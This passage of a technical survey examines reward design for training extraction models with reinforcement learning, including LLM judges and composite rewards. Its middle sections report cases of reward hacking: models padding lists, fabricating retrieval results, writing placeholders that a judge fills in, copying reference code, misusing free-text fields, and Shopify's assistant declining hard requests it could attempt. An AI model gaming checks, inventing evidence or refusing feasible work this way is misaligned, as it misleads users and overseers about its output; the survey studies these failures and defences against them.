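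The reward compares predicted and gold words by group. A program first reduces each word to its base form, so that "happier" becomes "happy", and then merges synonyms such as "joyful" and "happy". Next, it uses an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions around a few broad ones, to replace each specific emotion with its broad one. It then removes duplicates, calculates F1 between the predicted and gold groups, and averages the result over five different wheels.

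During testing, Lian and colleagues saw that the trained model gave long lists of emotion words. An emotion wheel might put the gold words "worried" and "sad" under fear and sadness, respectively.

| Model's answer | Groups after merging | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| worried | fear | 0.67 |
| worried, anxious, nervous, uneasy | fear | 0.67 |
| worried, sad | fear, sadness | 1.00 |
| worried, angry | fear, anger | 0.50 |

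The three extra words in the second row do not lower the score. Adding a word from a second group to "worried" gains 0.33 if it is right and loses 0.17 if it is wrong, so the guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right exceeds one in three. Using five wheels may encourage even longer lists, because two words that share a group on one wheel can belong to different groups on another.

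To discourage this, Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a length penalty. With n predicted words and m gold words, the penalty is 1 if n is no greater than m. Otherwise it takes one of three forms:

- P₁ = 1 / (n − m + 1)
- P₂ = m / n
- P₃ = log m / log n

| Gold words | Predicted words | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
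| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Lian and colleagues describe P₃ as the mildest, which is true when there are at least three gold words. With a single gold word, log m is zero, so one extra word reduces the reward to zero.

All three penalties stopped the long lists and lowered the model's score only slightly, from 68.39 without a penalty to between 67.60 and 68.05 with one. Over three runs, the differences between the penalties were about as small as the variation between runs. Lian and colleagues prefer P₂ and P₃ because the strict P₁ caused the reward to deteriorate. They also ran a control that most extraction papers lack, supervised training on the same two data sets. It reached only 62.84, so most of the gain came from the reward and not from extra data or longer lists.

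On four tests that require only labeling a clip as positive or negative, the model scored about 1.3 points lower on average than its supervised predecessor, partly because it added nuanced emotion terms when a plain label was enough.

This method handles new words, but not new kinds of category. The wheels contain a fixed set of broad emotions, and the program can place "wistful" only because someone has already worked out how to group emotions. No comparable grouping exists for every event or relation that a document might contain.

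### Language models as judges

A judging model can recognise from the sentence about Leeds that hammers used in an attack are weapons and that nobody reported a theft. But its mistakes become part of the reward. Lian and colleagues tried a judge that compared the model's descriptions of a clip and rewarded the better half of them. Performance was worse than with no reinforcement learning.

Liang, Lin and colleagues (March 2026), in *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs*, relied on a judge more heavily. Their system, LiteCoST, takes a question and a set of long documents and extracts a table, graph or passage from which another model can answer. It chooses the columns to suit each question, so their names have no fixed wording. GPT-4o wrote the reference tables, and Liang and colleagues kept those that led to the right answer. The reward for a small model's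 table is:

answer score = 0.3 × structure + 0.7 × meaning

A program checks the structure, such as whether rows and columns line up. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini compares the content with the reference and scores it from 0 to 100, and the program rescales that score to between 0 and 1. The full reward adds a format score and a process score. For the process score, a judge decides whether each written step agrees with the reference.

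The judge's instructions correctly accept "10M" for "10,000,000" and "Microsoft" for "Microsoft Corp.", but they also wrongly give "Revenue" and "Operating Income" as an example of different names with the same meaning. Operating income is what remains of revenue after operating costs. A company with revenue of $100 million and operating costs of $80 million has an operating income of $20 million, yet the instructions tell the judge to accept a table that puts the $100 million under "Operating Income". This one-line mistake can affect how every financial table in training is scored.

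On financial questions, training raised a 3B model's average score from 49.37 to 76.95 and a 7B model's from 62.10 to 79.93, slightly above GPT-4o's 79.32. When Liang and colleagues removed the outcome reward, which covers both the judged answer and its format, the scores fell by 4.40 and 4.50 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from SFT on GPT-4o's tables and the process reward, but there is no result for SFT alone to show how much each contributed.

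GPT-4o also answered the test questions from the extracted tables and graded those answers. This setup might favor a model trained partly on GPT-4o's output and GPT-4o-mini's scores. However, the 7B model also gained between 9 and 24 points on four sets of questions scored by F1 against reference answers, which supports the improvement. GPT-4o still answered those questions from the tables.

### What judges get wrong

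Laskar and colleagues tested eight language models as judges of relations extracted from biomedical texts. Each judge saw the source, the gold relations and a model's answer, then counted how many relations the answer contained and how many were correct. A judgement was accurate only if both counts matched a human's. Most judges were accurate less than half the time, and the best, GPT-4o-mini, was accurate between 48% and 59% of the time on the three data sets.

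This test is strict because a count that is off by one fails the whole judgement. Loose prose in the answers also caused some of the errors. When the extracting model wrote JSON instead, accuracy rose by about 15% on average, and on one data set GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 43.20% to 67.20%. A program can count JSON items without error, so the judge only has to decide whether two items match when the reward is computed. Fine-tuning a 7B judge on human judgements about a different kind of relation also raised its accuracy on drug targets from 61.78% to 75.75%.

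The wording of the question also matters. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, tested three models on pairs of database records that might describe the same thing. In one set-up, the judge received another system's verdict, "match" or "non-match", and rated how well the evidence justified it. The chance that it rated a correct verdict above an incorrect one ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guessing. When the models received only the two records and decided whether they matched, they separated matches from non-matches almost perfectly for distinctive names and scored 0.93 to 0.95 for medical terms. Most of the non-matching pairs were random and therefore easy. Both methods can fail on harder cases, such as distinguishing the 2001 film *The Fast and the Furious* from the film series of the same name. Still, it would be better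 to base a reward on the question "Do these two values mean the same?" than on "Is this extraction justified?"

Judges are often too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Suppose a judge with these error rates assessed 100 proposed new categories, of which 20 were sound. It would accept about 17 of the sound ones and 27 of the others, so most of the proposals it rewarded would be unsound. If half the proposals were sound, only 29% of those it accepted would be unsound. A judge of this kind is therefore least useful early in training, when the model still makes many poor proposals. Some judges are too strict instead, such as a specialised model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Models in training can also learn to exploit a lenient judge, as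 happened in later experiments with extraction rewards.

Agreement with people is limited evidence that a judge scores well, because people disagree about what makes a good answer. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers. For extraction, the relevant group is the people who will use the records, and an accountant and a layperson may disagree about "Revenue" and "Operating Income".

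Judges also add expense and processing time. GPT-4o-mini added about $10 to each of Liang and colleagues' training runs, which used small models and five samples per question. *DTScribe* (2026) reports that using a judge to correct extractions after training raised processing time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds and improved accuracy by around 2%.

One way to limit the cost and errors of a judge is to keep it out of training. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *SCRIBES*, trained models to write short programs that extract facts from similar pages of a website. Each program has to work on up to 13 pages, and a judge would have to assess the facts from every page. During training, they instead matched extracted facts to gold facts by spelling similarity and used the resulting F1 as the reward. They used a judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, only for the final test, where a 32B model scored 28.1 after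 training, compared with 19.4 for the same base model with worked examples and up to three attempts. Spelling similarity cannot recognise "hepatic carcinoma" as "liver cancer", but training on it still improved the score from a separate judge.

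## 2025 to 2026: How models exploit extraction rewards

A model can exploit a reward even without a lenient judge. F1 rewards some guesses that are probably wrong, even when a program computes it against an error-free gold annotation.

### When a guess raises F1

Suppose a record has TP correct items among the P it returns, and the gold annotation has G. The model could add one more item, which has a probability p of being right. The new item adds 1 to P in either case and adds 1 to TP only if it is right, so the expected F1 changes from 2TP / (P + G) to 2(TP + p) / (P + G + 1). The second figure is larger when:

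p > TP / (P + G) = F1 / 2

A guess therefore raises the expected reward whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the current F1. For example, if a record has 4 items, 2 of them correct, and the gold annotation has 5, its F1 is 4/9, or 0.44. Adding a correct item raises the F1 to 0.60 and adding a wrong one lowers it to 0.40, so any guess with more than a 22% chance of being right raises the expected F1. The table compares F1 with two other rewards for the same record.

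| Reward | A guess helps if its chance of being right exceeds | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0 | 0% |
| F1 | TP / (P + G) | 22% |
| Precision | TP / P | 50% |

The same threshold applies to several guesses at once. If the model adds ten items that each have a 25% chance of being right, an average of 2.5 are right and F1 rises to 9/19, or 0.47. But precision falls from 50% to 32%, and the user receives 7.5 more false values.

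F1 limits over-generation because wild guesses lower it. But a guess raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct is above a certain threshold. This threshold never exceeds 50%, so even a guess that is more likely wrong than right can qualify. The threshold is lowest for weak models and hard documents. If nothing in the record is correct yet, any guess with some chance of being correct raises the expected reward.

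Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on what the user wants. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) calls a reward hackable if some change in the model's behaviour raises the average reward while lowering the average of the true objective. If a user values each correct item at +1 and each false one at −1, the original record is worth 0 and the record with ten guesses is worth −5 on average, although its F1 is higher. A user who checks every item by hand anyway might prefer the longer list.

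### Rewards that ignore extra items

Most of the documented exploits come from tasks related to extraction. Among the cases below, only Chart-RVR studies extraction in the strict sense, and it does so from charts instead of text. Shopify's assistant comes close because it turns a written request into a structured filter. The others score tool calls, critiques or short answers against a reference.

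In *One Policy Is Enough* (August 2026), Dariani, Wu and colleagues trained a 7B model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. Each call is a record with a tool's name and typed arguments. The gold annotation lists the calls that solve the question, 3.15 on average. One of the rewards was recall, the share of gold calls that the model made. After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, and about half of them repeated a tool it had already used. In 97% of attempts, it used up its allowance without giving an answer.

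The fix replaced recall with F1 and counted every repeated call as an error. The model then averaged 3.06 calls per question and always finished. The table shows the percentage match between the model's tool choices and the gold annotation.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 85.09 | 86.17 | 85.62 |
| Recall | 19.70 | 98.25 | 32.82 |
| F1 | 94.33 | 89.98 | 92.11 |

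Training on recall left the model performing far worse than it did without training. When trained on F1, the model made slightly fewer calls than the gold annotation contains, so the incentive to guess did no visible harm. The model started with an F1 of about 86%, so a guess would help only if it had more than about a 43% chance of being correct. A model that starts at 30% would have much more to gain from guessing.

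F1 also depends on how the program counts repeats. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote critiques, which a judge compared with human critiques. The model wrote far too many when it was rewarded for recall. With an F1 reward, it began repeating the same critique late in training, and its reward for matching kept rising while its reward for the final result fell. Ordinary F1 would penalise the copies, so the judge was probably counting each one as another match. If people wrote four critiques and the model writes one that matches, F1 is 0.40. Writing that critique three times, with each copy counted as a match, would raise F1 to 0.86. The fix was to instruct the judge to check for repeated arguments first.

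### Long answers and filler

In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions using a simulated search engine. In preliminary experiments in May 2025, the models gave very long answers, which raised the chance of including the right one. The paper calls the reward "exact match", but the check probably accepted any answer that contained the gold text, since a strict exact match would reject a long answer.

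Sun and colleagues replaced it with an F1 over words:

R = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the gold answer)

If the gold answer is "Christopher Nolan", a list of four directors' full names now scores 0.40 instead of 1. However, the new reward still favours hedging. If two directors are equally likely, naming one scores 0.50 on average, while naming both always scores 0.67. The final test used exact match, under which naming both scores zero, so a model that had learned to hedge would have done badly.

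In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained models to convert a chart into a data table, reason about it and answer a question. The length reward gave one point to outputs between 150 and 400 tokens long. Some models exploited it by adding blank lines or repeating the same step, and training sometimes collapsed permanently. The researchers then gave half a point to outputs that reached 100 tokens, so that outputs would lengthen gradually. They also gave nothing to outputs with more than five line breaks in a row, though this rule doesn't catch repeated steps.

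### Invented evidence

*Efficient and Transferable Agentic Knowledge Graph RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents KG-R1, a 3B model that answers questions by querying a knowledge graph, a database of entities and the relations between them. As part of its reward, the model gets a point if a correct entity appears anywhere in the information it retrieves.

In one training run, the model began to write the "retrieved" results itself, in the database's format. When asked who directed *Inception*, it wrote a result listing Christopher Nolan, Barack Obama, Elon Musk, Albert Einstein and Michael Jordan, then answered that Nolan had directed the film with the other four as co-directors. A long invented list is more likely to include a correct entity, much as a long answer was in ZeroSearch.

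The paper reports this behaviour under PPO, which it tried as an alternative to its usual GRPO-style training. PPO reached 59.62% accuracy on one set of questions, compared with 82.75% for the usual method, and the paper concludes that group-relative training is more stable. But the PPO run also omitted the rewards for valid queries at each step. Omitting them under the usual method lowered accuracy to 69.29%, so they account for part of the gap.

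Changing the algorithm doesn't remove the flaw. A more direct fix would be to compute the retrieval reward from the database's own log, which the model cannot write to. Extraction has a similar weakness when the model must quote the passage supporting each value. A program should check that the quotation appears in the source text before rewarding it.

### Valid filters in the wrong field

Shopify's assistant Sidekick helps merchants run their online shops. *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, the written version of a July 2025 talk by McNamara, Lafferty and Garner, describes how Shopify trained it with GRPO. The reward combined programs that checked syntax and schema with language models that judged the content.

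The model found three ways around this reward. It explained why it could not help instead of attempting difficult requests. It invented identifiers and used values that the schema does not permit. And it used customer tags as a catch-all. When a merchant asked for customers whose status was enabled, the correct filter was:

```
customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'
```

The model wrote this instead:

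```
customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'
```

Merchants can put any word in a tag, so the filter is valid, but it selects the wrong customers. An extraction model can similarly produce valid but wrong output by putting information in a free-text field such as "notes" or a category called "other".

Agreement between Shopify's judges and people had reached 0.61 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, close to the 0.69 agreement among people. But Shopify measured this on samples of real conversations, and training can produce kinds of output that those samples do not contain.

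Shopify updated the programs and the judges to recognise the three exploits. Accuracy on the syntax checks rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation with human judgments rose from 0.66 to 0.75. The model trained with reinforcement learning then matched the one trained with SFT, a simpler method, on the quality of whole conversations, which the company considered the most important measure.

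### How a rare exploit spreads

An exploit usually starts in a few samples, and GRPO can reinforce those samples strongly. If m of the n outputs in a group receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the advantage of each rewarded output is:

A = √((n − m) / m)

| Rewarded outputs in a group of 16 | Advantage of each | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
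| 4 | 1.73 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3.87 | 0.94 |

*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the same pattern: the more outputs in a group score zero, the larger the advantage of each one that succeeds. This helps the model learn from a rare legitimate success, but does harm when only an exploit succeeds. *Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write code for graphics processors, attributes a small model's tendency to copy the reference program it was supposed to replace to this effect. Switching to a stronger model reduced the problem, but that model still rewrote only the trivial parts until a new check gave zero reward to any output that called the original library.

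An exploit also changes the advantages of the honest outputs in its group. Suppose three honest outputs have F1 scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and a fourth gets 1.0 through a scoring flaw.

| Output | Reward | Advantage in a group of the three honest records | Advantage with the exploit in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.4 | −1.22 | −0.99 |
| Honest | 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.55 |
| Honest | 0.6 | +1.22 | −0.11 |
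| Exploit | 1.0 | | +1.65 |

Training would now make even the best honest record less likely. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) calls this a structural weakness of group-relative training. It assesses each output in two ways, uses both assessments to estimate how reliable the reward is, and shrinks the update when reliability is low.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies minor reward terms, such as a small length bonus, when every attempt in a group fails the main task. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this effect in models that act over many steps. According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), training can avoid the resulting collapse by leaving out the division or by dropping groups in which every attempt fails. Sinha and colleagues used a milder fix in Chart-RVR, dividing only when the standard deviation is greater than 1.

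### Predicting when exploitation takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, found in October 2026 that a low rate of reward exploitation before training is not a reliable sign that it is safe to go ahead. They studied programming, not extraction, and deliberately left a loophole in the reward. In the main set-up, the model could write its own test function and earn full marks by passing it instead of the real tests. They recorded 325 training runs with two Qwen models and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half the samples exploited the loophole.

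Some models that exploited the loophole more often at the start took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied with the order of the problems, the number of samples per problem and the learning rate, and it differed between repeated runs with identical settings. In a second set-up, where the model could see some of the tests, solutions that wrote the expected answers directly into the code were rare at first, and less common than other faulty solutions that passed the visible tests, but they eventually dominated.

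Exploitation started earlier with larger groups. If one output in a thousand contains an exploit, a group of 16 has a 1.6% chance of including one, while a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance. A lone exploit also gets a larger advantage in the larger group, 7.94 instead of 3.87. Exploitation also started earlier when training began with easy problems. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for late in training, when few legitimate successes compete with the exploit. That fits the explanation in *Kevin*.

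Their simulator, SimHack, tracks the probability that the model will solve each problem honestly, exploit the loophole or do neither. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6B model and used it to predict the onset of exploitation in a 4B model under new settings. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates based on five real runs with the new settings. They then used it to choose among orderings of the problems. In real training, the chosen orderings delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four standard ones, and the model solved slightly more problems honestly before the onset. The loophole remained, so the delay is useful only if training stops before exploitation begins.

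For extraction, a low rate of padding or invented values in the first samples is therefore weak evidence of safety. The developer has to keep measuring that rate throughout training.

### Defences and their limits

The cheapest defence is to balance each term in the reward with one that pulls the other way. Precision did this for recall in the chemistry experiment, and Adjali and colleagues pair a penalty for surplus items with a reward for coverage. A developer who finds F1 too tolerant of guesses can give precision more weight:

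F_β = (1 + β²)TP / (P + β²G)

With β = 1 this is ordinary F1. With β = 0.5, the threshold for a useful guess in the earlier example rises from 22% to 38%. But the model also omits more items, because leaving out some that it could have guessed now earns a higher reward.

Correcting one exploit can also lead to the opposite one. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained models on mathematics with a judge that scored each step of a solution. When the reward included the average score per step, the models split simple operations into many easy steps. When the reward was instead divided by the number of steps, the models put the whole solution into one step.

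A second defence is to evaluate the model with a measure that is not part of the reward. Dariani and colleagues rewarded only the tool calls but also checked the final answers. For a Llama model already trained with SFT, reinforcement learning raised the F1 for tools from 94.75% to 95.93%, but the share of correct answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%, a drop that the reward alone would not have shown. The drop was 11 answers out of 200, and two other models improved, so chance may explain some of it.

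In Chart-RVR, the share of correct final answers on charts in unfamiliar styles rose from 29.6% to 53.4%, but the average error in the extracted tables also rose, from 0.99 to 1.22. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data raised the error slightly more, so the likely cause is the training data rather than exploitation of the reward. The answer score would still have misled anyone who needed the tables.

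The second measure must not share the reward's flaw. Computing F1 on new documents won't reveal excessive guessing if the guesses raise F1 there too. Reporting precision, recall and the number of items extracted per document separately would reveal it.

Some exploits only become clear when a person reads the outputs. *Debate as Reward* (2026) trained a model to propose scientific ideas and used a judge that could see the abstract of a real paper. The average reward stayed near zero for six passes through the data, then climbed to almost 1 by the eleventh. The researchers read the samples with full marks and found placeholders such as "your answer here". The judge had been filling in the missing idea from the abstract and then marking its own work as correct. In extraction, a judge that sees the gold record could do the same for an empty form. The samples with the highest rewards are the best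 ones to read first, because a successful exploit will be among them. *Reward design for RL, grounded in a structured-extraction task* says Shopify's engineers probably also found their subtler cases partly by looking at the data.

Developers who can detect an exploit may want to add the detector to the reward. Deng and colleagues warn that this can teach the model to disguise the exploit so the detector misses it. If developers keep the detector out of the reward, they can still use it to decide when to stop training.

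## 2025 to 2026: Splitting the reward into separate checks

Suppose three outputs for the sentence about Leeds are correct except for the attacker, which should be "a gang". The first gives "gang", without the article. The second gives "two men", the people police arrested. The third gives "three youths", who appear nowhere in the sentence. Under exact matching, each output has 7 correct items out of 8 and an F1 of 0.875, although a trimmed phrase does far less harm than an invented one. If these three outputs were the whole group, the model would learn nothing from it.

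Adjali and colleagues argue that EventRL's reward, which was F1 alone, is too coarse to distinguish between invented triggers, unsupported arguments, extra items and omissions. From May 2025, several groups scored such properties separately and then had to combine the scores into one advantage.

### Adding the parts with fixed weights

Li, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond path selection*, trained a 7B Qwen model to find tasks, methods and data sets in scientific papers, and the relations between them. Before answering, the model quotes the words that support a relation and explains how they do so. The reward, R²GRPO, has four parts with adjustable weights:

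R = w₁ F1 + w₂ span + w₃ relevance + w₄ rule

- **Span** is the average word overlap between the extracted entities and the gold ones, so "gang" for "a gang" earns 0.5.
- **Relevance** gives credit if the quoted evidence occurs in the source. Above a certain length, it subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of the quotation's share of the sentence. Otherwise the model could quote the whole sentence every time.
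- **Rule** gives credit for reasoning that follows certain patterns, such as "leads to" or "rule implies". If the program looks only for such phrases, a model could earn this part by scattering them about.

The table gives F1 for relations, on papers like those used in training and on papers unlike them.

| Training | Similar papers | Different papers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 42.22 | 19.45 |
| GRPO, F1 reward only | 48.84 | 42.34 |
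| GRPO, four-part reward | 54.59 | 45.72 |
| SFT with a reasoning template | 56.02 | 50.74 |
| SFT with a reasoning template, then the four-part reward | 66.81 | 55.08 |

The extra parts added 5.8 points on similar papers and 3.4 on different ones. Entity scores rose by just over a point. The reasoning template, a fixed outline the model learns to fill in before answering, improved SFT by much more than the extra parts improved GRPO. Li and colleagues report no run that combines the template with the F1 reward alone, so it is unclear how much the extra parts contributed to the final 66.81.

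*Agents-K1*, from June 2026, bases most of its reward on content. An output earns 0.1 for each of two required tags, 0.1 if its answer is a JSON object, and up to 0.7 for F1. A well-formed record with every value wrong therefore gets 30% of the maximum, compared with 83% under RL-Struct. Once every output in a group has the right form, they all earn the same 0.3 for it, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's mean reward, so only differences in F1 affect training.

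For deeply nested records, Agents-K1 computes F1 for each top-level field and averages the scores. Suppose a paper's record should contain 40 experimental results and 2 limitations, and the model gets 36 results and no limitations right. Pooling all the values gives an F1 of 0.86, which hides the failure on limitations. Averaging the two fields' scores gives 0.45. The drawback is that each limitation counts twenty times as much as each result.

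### Penalties that multiply the reward

With a sum, good form can make up for bad content. Nonesung, Nitarach and colleagues (2026), in *Typhoon OCR 2*, avoid this by multiplying. Their models, released in November, read images of Thai, English and Chinese documents and return either the whole page or the fields that the user asks for. The reward is:

R = task score × max(0.6, 1 − 0.1k)

The task score depends on the request. For chart data, for example, it is an F1 score that counts numbers within 5% of the reference as correct. The number k is how many of eight kinds of structural error appear in the output. The eight include malformed tables, heavy repetition and categories outside the permitted list. An output that reaches the length limit without finishing earns zero.

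As in Youtu-Parsing-Omni, a record gets no reward for good form alone. A record with a task score of 0.9 and three kinds of error gets 0.63, slightly less than a clean record with a task score of 0.65. Because k counts kinds of error, fifty undefined categories reduce the reward by the same amount as one. Kinds of error beyond the fourth don't reduce it further.

SFT had made the 2B model more prone to getting stuck in endless repetition loops. On a test of 320 pages, the average number of pages with loops rose from 3.0 to 10.3. GRPO reduced it to 2.3 and raised the overall score from 77.0 to 79.3. About 14 fixed pages account for 84% of the improvement in text accuracy, so GRPO mostly repaired complete failures. Nonesung and colleagues did not measure the effect of each reward term. The model still scored only 21.0 out of 100 on extracting key information from Thai documents.

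### When a trivial check outweighs F1

In a weighted sum, a part's influence depends on both its weight and how much it varies within the group. Suppose a developer adds 1 to the F1 of any output that lists its fields in the schema's order. The table compares two ways of computing the advantages for a group of four outputs.

| F1 | Order bonus | Sum | Advantage from the sum | Advantage if each part is normalised first |
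|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.87 | +0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.12 | −0.55 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.7 | +1.12 | +0.55 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 | +0.87 | −0.34 |

The order bonus has 20 times the variance of F1, so it determines the sign of every advantage computed from the sum. Training would make the most accurate record less likely and the least accurate one more likely. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three rewards in which one accounts for about 91% of the variance of the total. A smaller weight on the order bonus would help, but the right weight changes during training as the spread of each part changes.

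The last column uses a method that Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, published in January. It normalises each part within the group before adding:

Aᵢ = Σₘ wₘ (rᵢₘ − meanₘ) / stdₘ

Here rᵢₘ is the score of output i on part m, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's scores on part m. Liu and colleagues designed the method to preserve differences that summing the scores discards. Suppose a group has two outputs, each scored on two pass-or-fail checks. If one output fails both, ordinary GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. With separate normalisation, its advantage is twice as large if it passes both as if it passes only one.

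Another of the paper's examples does not work. Three outputs score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on the other, so every sum is 1 and GRPO learns nothing. The paper says that normalising the checks separately would give non-zero advantages here. But each output's second score is one minus its first, so the normalised values cancel exactly unless the checks have different weights.

In the table, separate normalisation restores a positive advantage for the most accurate record. It also makes a trivial check count as much as F1, because dividing by the standard deviation puts every part on the same scale. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that a part that barely varies for some prompt is scaled up the most. However, *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that over a whole batch, a part's total influence is proportional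 to the share of groups in which it varies, so a check for a rare but serious error contributes little.

Overlapping parts of a reward also count more than once. Olaleye and colleagues estimated that with four rewards for tool calls, shared variation made up 57% of the variance of the normalised sum. When they tried to remove the overlap mathematically, the training reward rose by 3.9%, but accuracy on new examples fell. In a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, their correction gave the less important one a negative weight, and the format score dropped from 0.67 to 0.13.

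The evidence that separate normalisation beats a plain sum is mixed. Liu and colleagues found it better on tool calling, mathematics and programming. Hu and colleagues compared the two methods on programming with seven rewards. The average scores of three smaller models differed by less than 0.2 points, while a 7B model gained 1.6 points.

Normalisation doesn't help when one goal is much easier than another, because the model tends to optimise the easy one however the rewards are weighted. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the easy reward only if the hard one has reached a threshold.

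### The six checks in EAGER

In September 2026, Adjali and colleagues applied separate normalisation to event extraction. Their system, EAGER, starts from GoLLIE-7B, an existing version of Code Llama trained to extract information according to written guidelines. They train it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose rewards are all equal. The reward has six equally weighted parts.

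| Part | How the program computes it |
|---|---|
| Validity | 1 if the output parses, otherwise 0 |
| Accuracy | Mean of six F1 scores for triggers and arguments |
| Groundedness | ½ (share of triggers found word for word in the source + share of arguments found there) |
| Over-generation | max(0, 1 − (surplus events + surplus arguments) / (n* + a*)) |
| Coverage | ½ [min(1, n/n*) + min(1, a/a*)] |
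| Span precision | Word overlap with the closest gold phrase, minus a penalty for extra words |

Here n and a are the numbers of events and arguments in the output, and n* and a* are the numbers in the gold annotation. Four of the six F1 scores cover finding triggers, giving them the right type, finding arguments and giving them the right role. The other two repeat the argument scores but also require each argument to belong to the right trigger.

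The gold annotation for Leeds has 2 triggers and 6 arguments. The next table shows how single changes to a perfect record affect four scores. It uses the simple F1 in place of EAGER's accuracy.

| Change | F1 | Groundedness | Over-generation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker becomes "two men" | 0.875 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker becomes "three youths" | 0.875 | 0.917 | 1 | 1 |
| Attacker left out | 0.933 | 1 | 1 | 0.917 |
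| Charge "armed robbery" added | 0.941 | 0.929 | 0.875 | 1 |

A fabrication lowers three of the four scores, while an omission lowers two. Suppose a group has four records, of which two are perfect, one adds the false charge and one omits the attacker. Under F1 alone, the omission gets a slightly worse advantage (−1.12) than the fabrication (−0.87). Summing the four normalised scores instead gives −1.70 for the omission and −3.76 for the fabrication. In this group, EAGER therefore discourages fabrication more than twice as strongly as omission. This ratio results from the overlap between the scores, not from any chosen weight.

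Two of the formulas have weaknesses. Coverage counts events and arguments without checking that they are right, so a record with the right number of values gets a full coverage score even if they are all wrong. The span rule, as printed, gives a score of 0 unless at least one argument is too long. A record that gives "a gang attacked" as the attacker but is otherwise perfect gets a span score of 0.86, while a perfect record gets 0. The code probably works differently, since the printed rule would train the model to copy too many words.

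### A real phrase in the wrong role

The groundedness check rejects "three youths" but accepts "two men", even though in the sentence the two men are the people arrested, not the attackers. The check only searches for the exact words in the text. Verifying their role in the event requires the gold annotation or a judge that reads the sentence.

Within a group of outputs, the groundedness check can even reinforce this kind of mistake. Suppose three outputs give "two men" as the attacker and one gives "three youths", which is not in the source. All four have the same F1, but the groundedness check gives "three youths" an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58, so training makes the wrong role more likely. This is still a partial improvement, because a user can find "two men" in the source and see the error.

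The check also favours short records. A model can get full marks for groundedness by quoting one trigger and one argument and leaving out everything doubtful. But an output with no events scores zero, even when the text describes none.

### Different distractors for each output

Splitting the reward into six scores does not help if all the outputs in a group are the same. In mathematics training, He and colleagues measured how often this happens using the collapse rate, which they define as the share of groups whose rewards have a standard deviation of practically zero. Across 245 training runs, the collapse rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. The runs also differed in model size and problem difficulty, which could affect both the collapse rate and the accuracy.

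To fix this, they add made-up rewards when computing the group's mean and standard deviation. If four outputs all score 1, for example, a made-up fifth reward of 0.5 gives each of the four an advantage of +0.5. This cut the collapse rate by about 60% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points. But all the outputs in such a group still get the same advantage, so the method cannot teach the model which of them is better.

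Adjali and colleagues create real differences within a group of outputs by varying the prompt, which is normally the same for the whole group. Each training prompt defines the event type that the text contains and ten distractors, which are event types that it does not contain. In EAGER, they sample four outputs per text and draw a new set of distractors for each output. They call this Schema-Contrastive Advantage Estimation.

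For the sentence about Leeds, one prompt might include Robbery among its distractors while the other three include types such as Marriage or Bankruptcy. The first prompt may lead the model to add a false Robbery record with a trigger and a target, which lowers F1 to 0.89. If the other three outputs are perfect, the output with the false record gets an advantage of −1.73. With the same harmless distractors in all four prompts, all four outputs might have been perfect, and DAPO would have discarded the group.

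In EAGER's training, the collapse rate was substantially lower with varied distractors. That alone does not prove that the model learned more, because some of the new differences in score are due to luck. An output can score above the group average just because its distractors were easy. This effect should cancel out over many samples, but it adds noise.

The variety may also help because the prompt at test time lists every event type in the schema, so a model that has practised with many distractors is better prepared. Lin and colleagues had already found that varying the prompts fixed much of SFT's weakness with new instructions. Adjali and colleagues do not report a run that varies the distractors between groups but not within them, which would distinguish between the two explanations.

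### Results on seven data sets

Adjali and colleagues trained one model on the combined training data of seven collections and tested it on new texts from each, so the model had already seen the event types in training. The table gives the average of the six F1 scores. The scores for EventRL and ADELIE come from the team's re-implementations.

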